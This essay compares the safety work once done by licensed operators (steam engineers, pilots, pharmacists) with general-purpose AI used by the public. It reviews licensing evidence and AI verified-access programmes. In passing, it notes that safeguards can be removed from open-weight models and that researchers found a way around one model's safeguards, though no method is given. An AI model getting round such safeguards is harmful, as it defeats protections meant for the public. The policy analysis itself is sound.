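# Safety design when the operator can be any member of the public

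## What trained operators did for safety, and what changes when anyone can give the orders

Safety design is the work of arranging a hazardous technology so that people can use it without serious harm. For most of the industrial era, it relied heavily on the operator, the person who directly controls a hazardous machine or process. Other people depended on an engineer to mind the boiler, a pilot to fly the aircraft, or a pharmacist to dispense drugs that kill at the wrong dose. Governments often required operators to hold a licence, a permission that an authority grants after checking someone's competence, identity or purpose, and can later withdraw. The US steamboat laws of the nineteenth century are an early example.

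General-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT do not need a trained operator. They take instructions in ordinary language from anyone with a phone, and they write software, explain chemistry, draft contracts and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. Someone or something else has to do the safety work that trained operators did, or it will not get done.

### Three operators at work

A boiler attendant around 1900 checked each morning that the boiler had plenty of water, then kept the water at the same level all day. *Maxims and Instructions for the Boiler Room*, Hawkins's manual from that period, lists sixty "don'ts" for the job, including reading newspapers on duty and letting anyone talk to you while you are firing. Most of the sixty are housekeeping. The ones about emergencies are harder, because the right action in one emergency is the wrong action in another. If the pressure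 rises past the permitted limit, the attendant should open the furnace doors and start the feed pump. If the water has sunk too low, he should rake out the fire, or smother it with damp ashes if it is too hot to rake, and he must not try to lower the pressure by feeding in water. He must also leave the safety valve alone, but if the whole building is burning, he should prop the valve open before he runs.

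Suppose a private pilot is due to fly home on a Sunday evening with a passenger who has to be at work in the morning. The forecast crosswind is 13 knots. The aircraft's manual allows 15, but the pilot has never handled more than 10. The flight is legal. *The PAVE Checklist* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises such a pilot to treat 10 knots as the limit until an instructor has provided more training. PAVE stands for the pilot, the aircraft, the environment and external pressures. The agency considers external pressures the most important to manage, because a waiting passenger can make a pilot ignore the other three. Often the skill lies in deciding to cancel, and the checklist suggests preparing for that by packing an overnight bag and warning the people at the destination of a possible delay.

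A pharmacist receives a prescription for methotrexate, 20 mg daily. Outside cancer treatment, patients take this drug once a week. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, a survey of pharmacies, explains that weekly regimens are so uncommon that patients and professionals easily mistake them for daily ones, and the overdose can be fatal. A pharmacist who knows this calls the prescriber. NABP, the US association of pharmacy boards, describes a case in which the pharmacist did not call. The prescriber had meant 20 mg weekly, the pharmacy's software allowed the pharmacist to bypass a high-dose alert, and the patient died. Prosecutors charged both the prescriber and the pharmacist.

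Pharmacists catch prescription errors much more often than such deaths occur. *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* (Vik, Weidemann and colleagues, 2020) examined records from 15 pharmacies. Out of 275,339 prescriptions, pharmacists had changed 2,262, or 0.8%, for a reason that might matter to the patient's health, such as a wrong strength, a dose too high or too low, or two drugs that interact. The study extrapolates this to more than 400,000 prevented errors a year across Norway. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the changes were for convenience, such as a smaller tablet for someone who had trouble swallowing.

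### The five jobs

Trained operators in these different trades contributed to safety in the same five ways. They had the skill to avoid mistakes, screened out people who should not have access, used judgment in cases nobody had foreseen, were accountable for the result, and reported faults to someone who could fix them.

Licence examiners mostly tested skill. In Hawkins's day they concentrated on whether a candidate knew the parts and proportions of boilers and had experience managing them. Experience mattered because manuals could not teach everything an engineer needed to know. Watson warned readers of *How to Run Engines and Boilers*, another handbook for engineers, that "No man was ever made an engineer by a book or by rules."

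Pharmacists are the most visible example of screening. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose. The prescriber is mainly responsible for this, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" and, for knowingly filling a sham prescription, faces the same penalties as the person who wrote it. Ship engineers have a narrower duty under the Code's *Master and chief engineer responsible*, which requires them to ensure that nobody tampers with a safety valve after an inspector has set and sealed it.

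Trained operators use judgment when the rules don't cover a situation. The FAA's handbook chapter on *Aeronautical Decision-Making* defines this judgment as a systematic way for a pilot to choose the best course of action in the circumstances. American law allows a pilot to break the flight rules in an emergency, as far as the emergency requires. The Norwegian pharmacy records give some idea of how often unforeseen cases arise. The software offered pharmacists a list of reasons for a change, but none of them fitted in 1,057 of the 2,262 important cases.

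A named person also had to answer for the result. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot both "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, so the person who would be blamed also has the power to refuse. Holding the operator responsible could be unfair. According to the record in *Burmaster v. T. & P.-M. P. Terminal R. R. of New Orleans*, the railway dismissed a locomotive engineer with eleven years in the post because his engine's boiler exploded in June 1921, about half an hour after he took charge of it. The railway later promoted his fireman.

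The Code of Federal Regulations' *Examination of boilers and machinery* requires a chief engineer who takes over a vessel's boilers to inspect them thoroughly and report anything in bad condition to both the owner's side and the government's marine inspector. Watson wanted the new man to climb inside with a hand-lamp. But a report only helps if somebody acts on it. Since 1996, American pharmacists and others have been reporting cases of methotrexate dosed daily instead of weekly to a national safety institute. The institute has published these errors in dozens of newsletters, yet patients still die of the same mistake. The pharmacy survey found that the recommended protections, especially software barriers, were not widely used.

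All of these people could make mistakes. Pharmacists sometimes click past alerts, for example, so it would be wrong to judge AI systems against a pharmacist who never does.

### Error and misuse

Throughout, "error" means harm that a user causes without intending any, and "misuse" means harm that a user intends. The methotrexate death was an error. Using a forged prescription to get opioids to sell is misuse.

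A measure that prevents error may not prevent misuse, and vice versa. The dose alert that should have saved the methotrexate patient would not stop the forger, who will have chosen an ordinary dose. Checking that the prescription is genuine would catch the forger but not the methotrexate error, since a real doctor sent that prescription. Training reduces error but can make misuse worse, because it also makes people with bad intentions more capable.

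Even among errors, a safety measure tends to prevent only particular kinds. Before Norway moved to electronic prescriptions, 1.5% of prescriptions were missing details about the patient or prescriber. Those mistakes disappeared after the change, but clinical errors remained. The software could require every field to be filled in, but this did not ensure that the contents made sense for the patient. An earlier Norwegian study had found pharmacists correcting clinical errors in 0.68% of prescriptions, and Vik and colleagues found 0.8% after the change. The two studies collected their data differently, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign of the fall that the system's designers had hoped for.

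A trained operator guarded against both error and misuse without anyone having to plan it, because the person who checked the dose on a prescription also checked the signature. When separate measures replace that person, designers need to specify which harm each measure prevents.

### Difficulty as an accidental barrier

Until recently, computers had a different protection. Nobody could make one do anything very new without writing in a formal language, which took months to learn.

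The best-known defence of that state of affairs is a short note by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). Its argument starts from the fact that a computer carries out whatever instructions it receives, including obvious mistakes. In machine code, the raw numerical instructions of the early days, a clerical slip produced a wrong answer. Later programming languages had rules strict enough that many slips broke one and produced an error message instead. Some people wanted to go further and instruct machines in their own native language, leaving more of the work to the machine.

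Dijkstra thought this rested on a false picture of the work. Communicating across an interface adds to the labour being divided between human and machine, so a badly chosen interface can increase the load on both. He pointed to mathematics, which he said stagnated while it was verbal and advanced rapidly once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it symbols. A formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude nonsense that ordinary language allows. He argued that the "naturalness" of our native tongues comes down to how easily we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

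Dijkstra's argument is about error. He did not claim that difficulty keeps the wrong people out, and he leaned toward wider access, writing that symbols let schoolchildren learn to do what once took genius.

A separate claim is that the need for training kept people out. Someone who wanted to write a computer virus, for example, first had to learn to program. Many would lose interest on the way, and the rest would spend months among teachers and colleagues who might pass on some professional habits or notice something odd. The difficulty therefore did part of the screening and guaranteed a minimum of skill. But it was a poor safety measure, because it selected for patience and schooling rather than good will. It must have kept out far more nurses and shopkeepers than criminals, and it was no obstacle to a hostile expert.

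### What plain language costs and what it gives

Dijkstra guessed that machines instructed in native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They were difficult to make, but they turned out to be easy to use, or at least to start using.

His point about hidden nonsense has held up better. A muddled program usually fails to run, so its author finds out, but a chatbot answers a muddled request fluently by guessing what the user meant, and the reply may not reveal the guess. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people systematically mistake this fluency for understanding. The paper is a conceptual framework, not an experiment, and its picture of language models as intuition without reasoning is out of date, but its claim about how people read fluent text does not depend on that picture. It concludes that human reason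 must stay in charge of what the machine produces. That leaves judgment to the user, which is riskier when the user has not had to pass an examination.

The technology that lets people give machines orders in plain language removed the need for a trained operator, but it can also do some of what the operator did. At the start of his note, Dijkstra mentions, without much sympathy, the people who hoped for "more sensible machinery" that would refuse to act on an obvious slip. Some of that machinery now exists. An AI system can ask what the user meant, point out that a dose looks like a weekly one, or decline to go on, none of which a boiler could do.

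A blunter reply to anyone who misses the old barrier is that easy access is the benefit. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) expresses the hope that AI will give people "the ability to do things they didn't think were possible". OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on its word. Operators controlled access, charged fees and worked set hours, and many people who could not afford a programmer or a lawyer went without. Bringing back difficulty for its own sake would burden every user in order to inconvenience the few who mean harm, and the most determined of those would carry on anyway. To the extent that most users mean no harm, this reply seems decisive against difficulty as such. It has less force against restrictions on particular dangerous uses, just as a pharmacy can sell aspirin to anyone and still restrict morphine.

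Far more people use ChatGPT than build with OpenAI's tools. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million developers who had ever built something with its tools, and more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT in a week. That is one person who could write the formal instructions for every 200 who simply typed into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's weekly total reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and on September 29 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion collective weekly users.

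With 1.2 billion users, even rare behaviour can involve many people. If one user in a million set out to do something seriously harmful in a given week (an invented rate, for illustration), that would be 1,200 people. No board of examiners could interview every user. But a company can change the model behind its service for all of them in a day, whereas better practice in boiler rooms spread one engineer at a time.

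### Who does the five jobs now

The word "operator" is ambiguous here because some AI companies use it for a business that builds a product on their model, such as an airline with a customer-service chatbot. The business writes standing instructions for the system but is not present when a passenger types a question, so it is more like the owner of the steamship than the engineer below deck. "Business customer" is a clearer name for it, and "operator" can then keep its older meaning of the person directly in control, which with a chatbot is whoever is typing.

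The machine now supplies much of the skill that operators once needed. A user can ask for a working program without knowing how to write one. But the user still has to judge whether the answer is right, and a beginner is badly placed to do that because he lacks the knowledge to write the program himself. A pilot, by contrast, can compare a crosswind with the strongest he has flown in and tell whether he lacks the experience for it.

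Screening now applies to the request rather than the person. Nobody examines members of the public before they start, beyond perhaps confirming an age or an email address. AI companies rely instead on safeguards, which are measures built into or around a system to prevent harmful use, such as refusals or automatic filters. Safeguards have little to work with beyond the text of a request. A pharmacist with doubts can call the doctor, but an AI system has only the user's word, and many questions in chemistry or computer security read the same whether a student or an attacker asks them. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, no company screens requests, and a user with some technical ability may remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

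A trained operator had both general knowledge and the local facts. Judgment is now split between the developer, the system and the user, and each lacks something the operator had. The developer decides in advance, through training and written policies, how the system should treat whole classes of cases. The system applies those decisions to each case as it arises, often with more general knowledge than any single professional has. The user knows the local facts, such as how tired he is or who is waiting at the airport, but may not realise that they matter enough to mention.

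Of the trained operator's jobs, answering for the result has the least satisfactory replacement. The AI system cannot lose its livelihood or go to prison. Users remain responsible under ordinary law for what they do, but they hold no licence that an authority could revoke, and someone whose account the company closes can often open another. Developers and business customers may have to pay for some harms, depending on how courts and legislatures assign liability. The pilot's rule gives one identifiable person both the authority to stop and the duty to answer for the result, and that arrangement is lost when any member of the public can be the operator.

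Reporting could improve. A ship's engineer told his inspector about the boilers in his charge, while a company that runs a system for a billion people can see patterns of failure that no individual would notice. But the company decides what to look for and whom to tell, unless the law specifies this. Users are a weak source of reports because they will not complain about a wrong answer they cannot recognise. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody collects its failures unless that person chooses to report them.

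The safety jobs that trained operators did are now divided among the user, the machine, the developer and the law, and nobody does some of them. Societies can respond in three ways. They can restrict the system, or its most dangerous functions, to people who have passed a check of competence, identity or purpose. They can build the system so that anyone can use it safely, whatever their skill or intentions. Or they can leave use open and enforce responsibility afterwards, through liability, penalties and the withdrawal of access from those who cause harm.

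## Licensing the operator: how it works and what it has achieved

Licensing has several parts and can fail at any of them. All these parts appear in the law that the U.S. Congress passed on August 30, 1852, to stop steamboats from blowing up.

### The parts of a licence

The law applied to engineers and pilots on passenger steamers. Inspectors sorted the engineers into classes, and each pilot's licence set the limits within which he could work. An engineer had to appear before a local board, which could certify him only if his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience" made him safe to trust with the job. The licence lasted a year and cost five dollars the first time and a dollar at each renewal.

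In return, licence holders had to tell the inspectors about every defect in the hull or steam machinery and report serious accidents promptly, or lose their licences. The board could question witnesses under oath, and if it found that incompetence or negligence had endangered lives, it had to suspend or revoke the licence. Anyone who thought the board had wronged him had thirty days to appeal. To stop a rejected man from applying at another port, customs officers sent each other the names of everyone whose licence a board had refused or revoked. An unlicensed engineer forfeited a hundred dollars for each offence, as did his employer.

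One clause gave licensed engineers some power to stop a river steamer. If the engineer on watch thought damaged machinery made it unsafe to go on, the crew had to moor the boat. The captain could overrule him, but the captain and owners were then liable, however careful they had been, for any resulting injury to passengers.

Modern licences combine these parts differently. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight time, a medical check, a written test and a test flight with an examiner. A certificate with fewer requirements is available for simpler aircraft. The private certificate covers particular kinds of aircraft and does not allow flying for hire. It never expires, but to fly as pilot in command, the holder must have completed a review with an instructor in the past two years. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend or revoke the certificate, and the pilot can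 appeal.

In the US, state boards license pharmacists, who must have a degree and pass an examination, to dispense prescription medicines. The prescription is in effect a second licence, which lets one patient obtain a stated quantity of one drug for a reason that a doctor has judged legitimate. Federal law allows no refills of the most tightly controlled drugs that doctors can prescribe, so the patient needs a new prescription each time. Pharmacies must report thefts and significant losses of controlled drugs to the federal government. Many non-prescription medicines can be sold without a pharmacist's check.

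### Steamboats before and after 1852

Congress's earlier attempt, an 1838 law, relied on boiler inspections and on liability after accidents, and it licensed nobody. The inspectors had no criteria to apply, and their only income was the five dollars a boat's owner paid for each inspection. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe these inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. Engineers were scarce on the western rivers, and some started work after a three-month apprenticeship.

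Most explosions happened at or near docks. A boat that stopped to load kept its fires burning to keep up steam. But on older boats the main shaft drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The water level sank, the fire heated bare metal, and the weakened boiler could burst. A competent engineer could prevent this, so the argument for licences was serious.

Engineers' associations pressed hard for licences. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes an engineer who told Congress in 1838 that "Engineers are the inventions that your committee should test". The associations also had a commercial motive, because untrained men were taking their members' jobs at lower wages. Boat owners wanted licences too. Langlois and colleagues suggest they hoped to shift some training costs onto the government and the engineers, or to stop one another from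 hiring unqualified men.

The 1852 law also regulated the boilers themselves. Every year, inspectors had to pump water into each boiler until the pressure reached one and a half times the working limit. A weak boiler splits under this test without the violence of a steam explosion. The working limit for a standard high-pressure boiler was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure was 165, whereas western owners had been used to running at 200 or more. The law also required stamped boiler plate, metal plugs that melted and released steam when a boiler overheated, and a water supply that worked while the boat stood still. The statute let inspectors decide whether to lock one safety valve away from the crew, although Langlois and colleagues describe the locked valve as compulsory.

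In their first three months, the inspectors at Louisville licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants. A list of proposed examination questions from about 1853 covers the strength of a boiler, the first thing to do on finding the water low, and the candidate's drinking habits. Drinking mattered a good deal. One local board refused a licence to a pilot named Hamilton for conduct that questions about boilers or river channels would not have revealed. On a Fourth of July trip, he had gone ashore for a drink at every landing and then returned to the wheel. He had also once let go of the wheel to shoot at the pilot of a passing boat. Hamilton sued the inspectors for $5,000 and lost.

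Enforcement was harder. In March 1853 alone, inspectors at Cincinnati cited fourteen people for employing unlicensed pilots and engineers. Some owners painted a different name on each side of a boat to confuse the inspectors. Engineers from Memphis had to travel 310 miles upriver or 460 miles downriver to sit the examination, and the boards there turned some of them away because they were strangers. Licensing also did not determine who ran the engine. An engineer from Cincinnati complained that on the Ohio River the second engineer doubled as carpenter, so when the boat struck something he went to mend the hull and left the engine to a third-class man.

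The engineers also resisted a device meant to check their work, the Evans safety guard, which used a heat-sensitive alloy to detect a dangerously hot boiler and raise an alarm. The Treasury had hundreds of boats fitted with it, and officials saw it as insurance against careless engineers. The engineers called it "humbug" and felt that it robbed them of control over their own machinery, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended its use. They may have been right about the device, which Bernhardt says apparently did not work well. But the episode shows a drawback of relying on a licensed profession, whose members have their own reasons to resist a design that makes them less necessary.

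### What the explosion figures show

Because river traffic grew enormously, Langlois and colleagues divided the number of explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled, for every year from 1825 to 1860. There were 0.0795 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 and 0.00786 in 1852, a tenfold improvement before most of the new law took effect. In 1853 the rate dropped to 0.00218, as the number of explosions fell from 16 the year before to 5.

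To separate the law's effect from the long decline, the study used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. It modelled the logarithm of the explosion rate using the year, the average age of the fleet, how heavily the boats were loaded with people, and a marker equal to 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. The marker's coefficient was −1.049, which means the explosion rate after the law was about 65% lower than the other factors would predict (*e* to the power −1.049 is about 0.35). Deaths fell further, by about 83%. The year's coefficient of −0.176 corresponds to a decline of about 16% a year regardless of the law. A similar marker for the 1838 law never had a significant effect.

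The study also tested false dates for the law. It found no significant drop with 1848 or 1850 and weaker drops with 1854 and 1856, so the break seems to date from the early 1850s.

Another test used data from the years before the law to project the explosion rate without it. For 1853, the projected rate was 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, more than four times the actual 0.00218. By 1860, the projected rate had fallen to 0.00373, while the actual rate had barely changed, at 0.00216. If the projected rate had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached the actual 1860 level around 1864. On this evidence, the law made river travel safer some years sooner and saved many lives, but much of the improvement may have happened without it. The projection may also overstate the law's early effect, since the projected rate for 1853 is higher than the actual rates in both 1851 and 1852.

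None of this evidence isolates the effect of licensing engineers. The regression has one variable for the whole law, so it cannot separate the effect of examining engineers from that of testing boilers. The licensing clauses took effect four months before the rest of the law reached the western rivers in January 1853, but yearly data are too coarse to separate the two. Ferries and tugs would not help as a comparison group either, because the law exempted them from both the inspections and the licences.

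Other changes around the same time may also have reduced explosions. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired the "doctor pump", which fed the boiler even when the boat was at the dock. This removed a leading cause of explosions no matter who was in the engine room. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. A regression with a smooth time trend accounts well for slow progress but can misattribute to the law a sudden improvement that came just before it. Langlois and colleagues conclude that legislation probably did cause the drop after 1852. They single out the law's pressure tests, and they suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than regulation did.

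In August 1853, an engineer who had lobbied for the law claimed in a letter, printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since January, compared with about 500 people in the same months of 1852. But 1852 had been unusually deadly, which was a large part of why Congress acted. Legislatures tend to pass safety laws after exceptional disasters, so the following year will usually look better even if the law does nothing.

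The regime also had gaps. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with about 2,300 people aboard, and more than 1,500 died. According to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, inspectors had certified the boat for 376 passengers. The 1852 law required licences for pilots and engineers but not for captains. Congress did not give inspectors the power to license captains until 1871.

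### What economists have found

Modern studies of licensing have better data than the steamboat study, but they mostly cover less dangerous jobs. Hartley and Kleiner (2026) estimate in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* that licences cover about 14% of workers in Denmark and more than 40% in India and South Africa. They also estimate that licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers.

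The most useful comparison is between US states that license a job and states that do not. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared similar workers across many such cases. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment in the occupation by 29%. Customers seemed to value licensing, since their willingness to pay rose enough to offset 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

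The 12% loss does not apply to dangerous technology. The estimate is weak evidence about jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, and when Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate to those jobs, they find that licensing is beneficial. They also assume that licensing has no effect on third parties, though they note that a mistake in construction work may hurt a passer-by who has no say in whom the builder hires. Protecting such people is the main reason to license boiler engineers or pilots. The effect on entry probably does apply, because a year of training deters people whether or not the job is dangerous.

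Licences can deter people without selecting for skill. Jackson, in *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, matched US licensing rules to workers' job choices from 2015 to 2022 and found that fees and minimum requirements for age and education account for much of the fall in entry to licensed occupations. He suggests this may explain why licensing is only weakly related to quality.

Established workers gain from that. Economists call the resulting alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported limits on alcohol in the United States, one for moral reasons and the other because the limits made smuggling profitable. American medicine may be an example, though few people want unlicensed surgeons. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) cites figures showing that the population over 64 grew by 140% between 1980 and 2025,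 while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34%. By 1857, licensed steam engineers and pilots in Alabama were also banding together to raise their fees.

Licences are popular, but there is limited evidence that they improve quality. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* finds little sign that they improve service, health or safety in developed countries. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists studies that found no effect on dental health from licensing dentists and none on test scores from certifying teachers, though it also records a few benefits. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its summary deserves some caution.

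Midwives are the important exception. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences, at different times and on different terms. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used those differences to estimate that the requirement reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%. They call this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health. The effect is still smaller than one might expect given licensing's reputation.

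One plausible reason licensing showed a benefit for midwives but not dentists is that many midwives in 1900 had no formal training, and a mistake at a birth could kill. Modern studies usually compare stricter and looser rules for people who already have years of schooling, so a further requirement has less left to improve. If this explanation is right, licensing does most good when operators would otherwise have no training and their errors can kill. The river engineers of the 1840s, with their three-month apprenticeships, fit that description fairly well.

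### Learner drivers

Driving is a different test of licensing because almost everyone eventually gets a licence. Graduated driver licensing lifts restrictions as drivers gain experience, instead of granting full permission after one exam. A teenager first drives only with a supervising adult, then alone but not late at night or with a carload of friends, and later without restrictions.

*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared US states from 1986 to 2007, a period in which they adopted graduated licensing at different times. In states with programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate among 16-year-old drivers was 26% lower than in states without such a programme. Among 18-year-olds, however, the rate was 12% higher, and for ages 16 to 19 together there was no significant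 difference.

The increase at 18 has at least two possible explanations. Some teenagers may have waited until they were old enough to escape the restrictions, then started driving with no supervised practice. Others may have gone through the programme but reached 18 with less experience of driving alone or at night. In either case, part of the benefit at 16 came from teenagers driving less rather than driving better. Less driving still protects other people on the road, but a fall in accidents after a licensing reform does not prove that the reform taught people to drive better.

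### Licences that check purpose

A skills test does not stop a skilled person who means harm. The four hijackers who flew the aircraft on September 11, 2001, all held American pilot certificates. For some materials, the buyer's intentions are the main danger, so the licensing authority has to examine those instead.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 restricts who may obtain certain chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be used to make explosives. Professionals may obtain them if they can show that they need them for their trade, business or profession, which includes part-time farming. Members of the public may not acquire, possess or use them unless their country has chosen to run a licensing scheme, and then only up to a legal limit.

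An authority that runs such a scheme considers why applicants need the chemical, whether a safer alternative would work, how they will store it, and their background, including any criminal convictions. A licence can last up to three years, and the authority can revoke it. The regulation does not require a chemistry exam, and a high mark in one would not show that an applicant could be trusted with the chemical.

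Sellers do much of the daily work. Before supplying a professional, a shop or wholesaler must check the customer's identity and line of business and obtain a statement of the intended use. It must keep the record for eighteen months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The seller is in a similar position to a pharmacist dispensing a controlled drug, except that no doctor has vouched for the customer.

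Purpose is much harder to verify than skill. An examiner can watch a trainee pilot land a plane, but a buyer can lie about why he wants a chemical, and the seller does not see what he does with it after the sale. The authority and the seller can check only substitutes for purpose, such as a registered business or a clean criminal record. A criminal with a genuine business can pass these checks, while a hobbyist with a harmless project can fail them. A purpose licence is therefore better at making misuse harder and leaving a trail for investigators than at identifying who is dangerous.

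### Where licensing works

Licensing suits a task with clear limits. An examiner could list what a steam engineer had to do on an ordinary day and in an emergency, and ask about each, and the same is true of flying a light aircraft. But an examiner would have nothing definite to test before licensing someone to use electricity or to ask questions about chemistry, and an applicant who was refused would lose access to much of ordinary life.

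The skill must also be one that an examiner can test, as a flight examiner does by watching a landing. An authority that can only demand a fee or a number of years at school will keep people out without learning much about who is safe, which is the pattern Jackson found.

An authority can examine every operator thoroughly only if it has few operators or many examiners. The Louisville board dealt with 439 people in three months and had time to ask about their habits. Large numbers don't rule out licensing, since American states license well over 200 million drivers, but each driver gets a brief test and may not take another for decades.

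Licensing also requires that somebody can see the licensed activity. A steamboat tied up at a known wharf and displayed its inspection certificate, and a car carries a number plate that any police officer can read. Chemicals are out of sight once the customer leaves the shop, which is why the European rules focus so heavily on the sale. The owners who painted two names on one boat exploited the weak point of the 1852 law, because an inspector who could not identify a boat could not enforce the law against the people running it.

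## Licences for AI users: the proposals and the access programmes now running

A government can license the companies that develop AI or the people who use it. Most of the attention has gone to developers. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Licensing users would bring back the requirement for a qualified operator, like the engineer who runs a boiler.

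### Two proposals

A 2023 Time essay takes the armed forces as its model. They give very powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30 and many new to the equipment. Recruits must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they steer a ship or fire a weapon, and more complicated and lethal systems have stricter requirements. An aircraft carrier and its pilots must also qualify together. Even a qualified officer must ask the ship's captain before launching certain weapons.

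The essay proposes treating potentially dangerous AI systems in the same way. Vetting would help keep out people who mean harm, such as stalkers. Training would help well-meaning people who don't understand the technology, such as a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to prepare a legal brief. For the most dangerous work, such as designing biological agents, each user would have a personal number, like the one on a driver's licence, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse. Organisations would have to qualify too. National and state governments could run the qualifications, starting with small pilots.

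The essay concedes that qualifications would exclude some people, add bureaucracy and differ from place to place, and that they might only make things harder for a determined criminal. It argues that without them, safety depends entirely on engineering rules, which are also slow and bureaucratic and will never be enough on their own.

The "AI driver's licence" is a lighter scheme. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would take a course of roughly five to twelve hours on safe and ethical use, probably online, and pass an exam. An international standards body such as ISO would write the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Governments would audit the issuers and penalise unlicensed users and the AI providers that served them. Supporters point out that society already accepts licensing for cars, which are useful to nearly everyone but can kill. They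 present the licence as one layer of protection among several.

This scheme mainly aims to reduce misuse, but it leaves out background checks because they would make the licence slower to get, more expensive and less popular. A criminal can give the expected answers in an ethics exam as easily as anyone else. The course would do more to prevent mistakes than misuse, because it would teach careful people what the systems get wrong.

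The licence's scope is also a problem. It would apply to systems in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, which depends largely on what people use a system for. It could therefore cover a recruiter's software for sorting job applications but miss a general chatbot. If the scheme were extended to every chatbot user, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users alone would need 6 billion hours of study, at five hours each.

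The licences that now exist are much narrower than either proposal. AI companies issue them for particular dangerous uses, mainly in computer security and biology.

### From invitations to applications

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would not release it widely. It began by giving access to companies it had chosen, which would use the model to prepare their defences, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It picked them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, which makes the programme closer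 to an invitation than a licence. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, which is too many to pick by hand.

A restriction on some users can block all of them if the provider cannot tell who they are. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions.

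Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, but filters pass some security and biology requests to a less capable model. Mythos has looser restrictions and is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. This is an example of verified access, in which an AI company loosens restrictions for users whose identity, work or organisation it has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes that give access to the latest version of Mythos, one for security teams and one for life scientists.

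### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* took its present form on October 6, 2026, and divides applicants into three tiers. The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and building tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
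| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Staff background checks | Not required | Required | Required |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

All applicants must prove their identity. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. For the upper tiers, the organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

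Anthropic first considers professional skill at the Red Team tier, and it does not test applicants itself. A company's own red team can submit outside certificates such as OSCP or GPEN, published research, or a redacted report of an earlier test. A specialist testing firm can submit an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This resembles the captain's permission in the Time essay, except that Anthropic relies solely on the organisation's confirmation.

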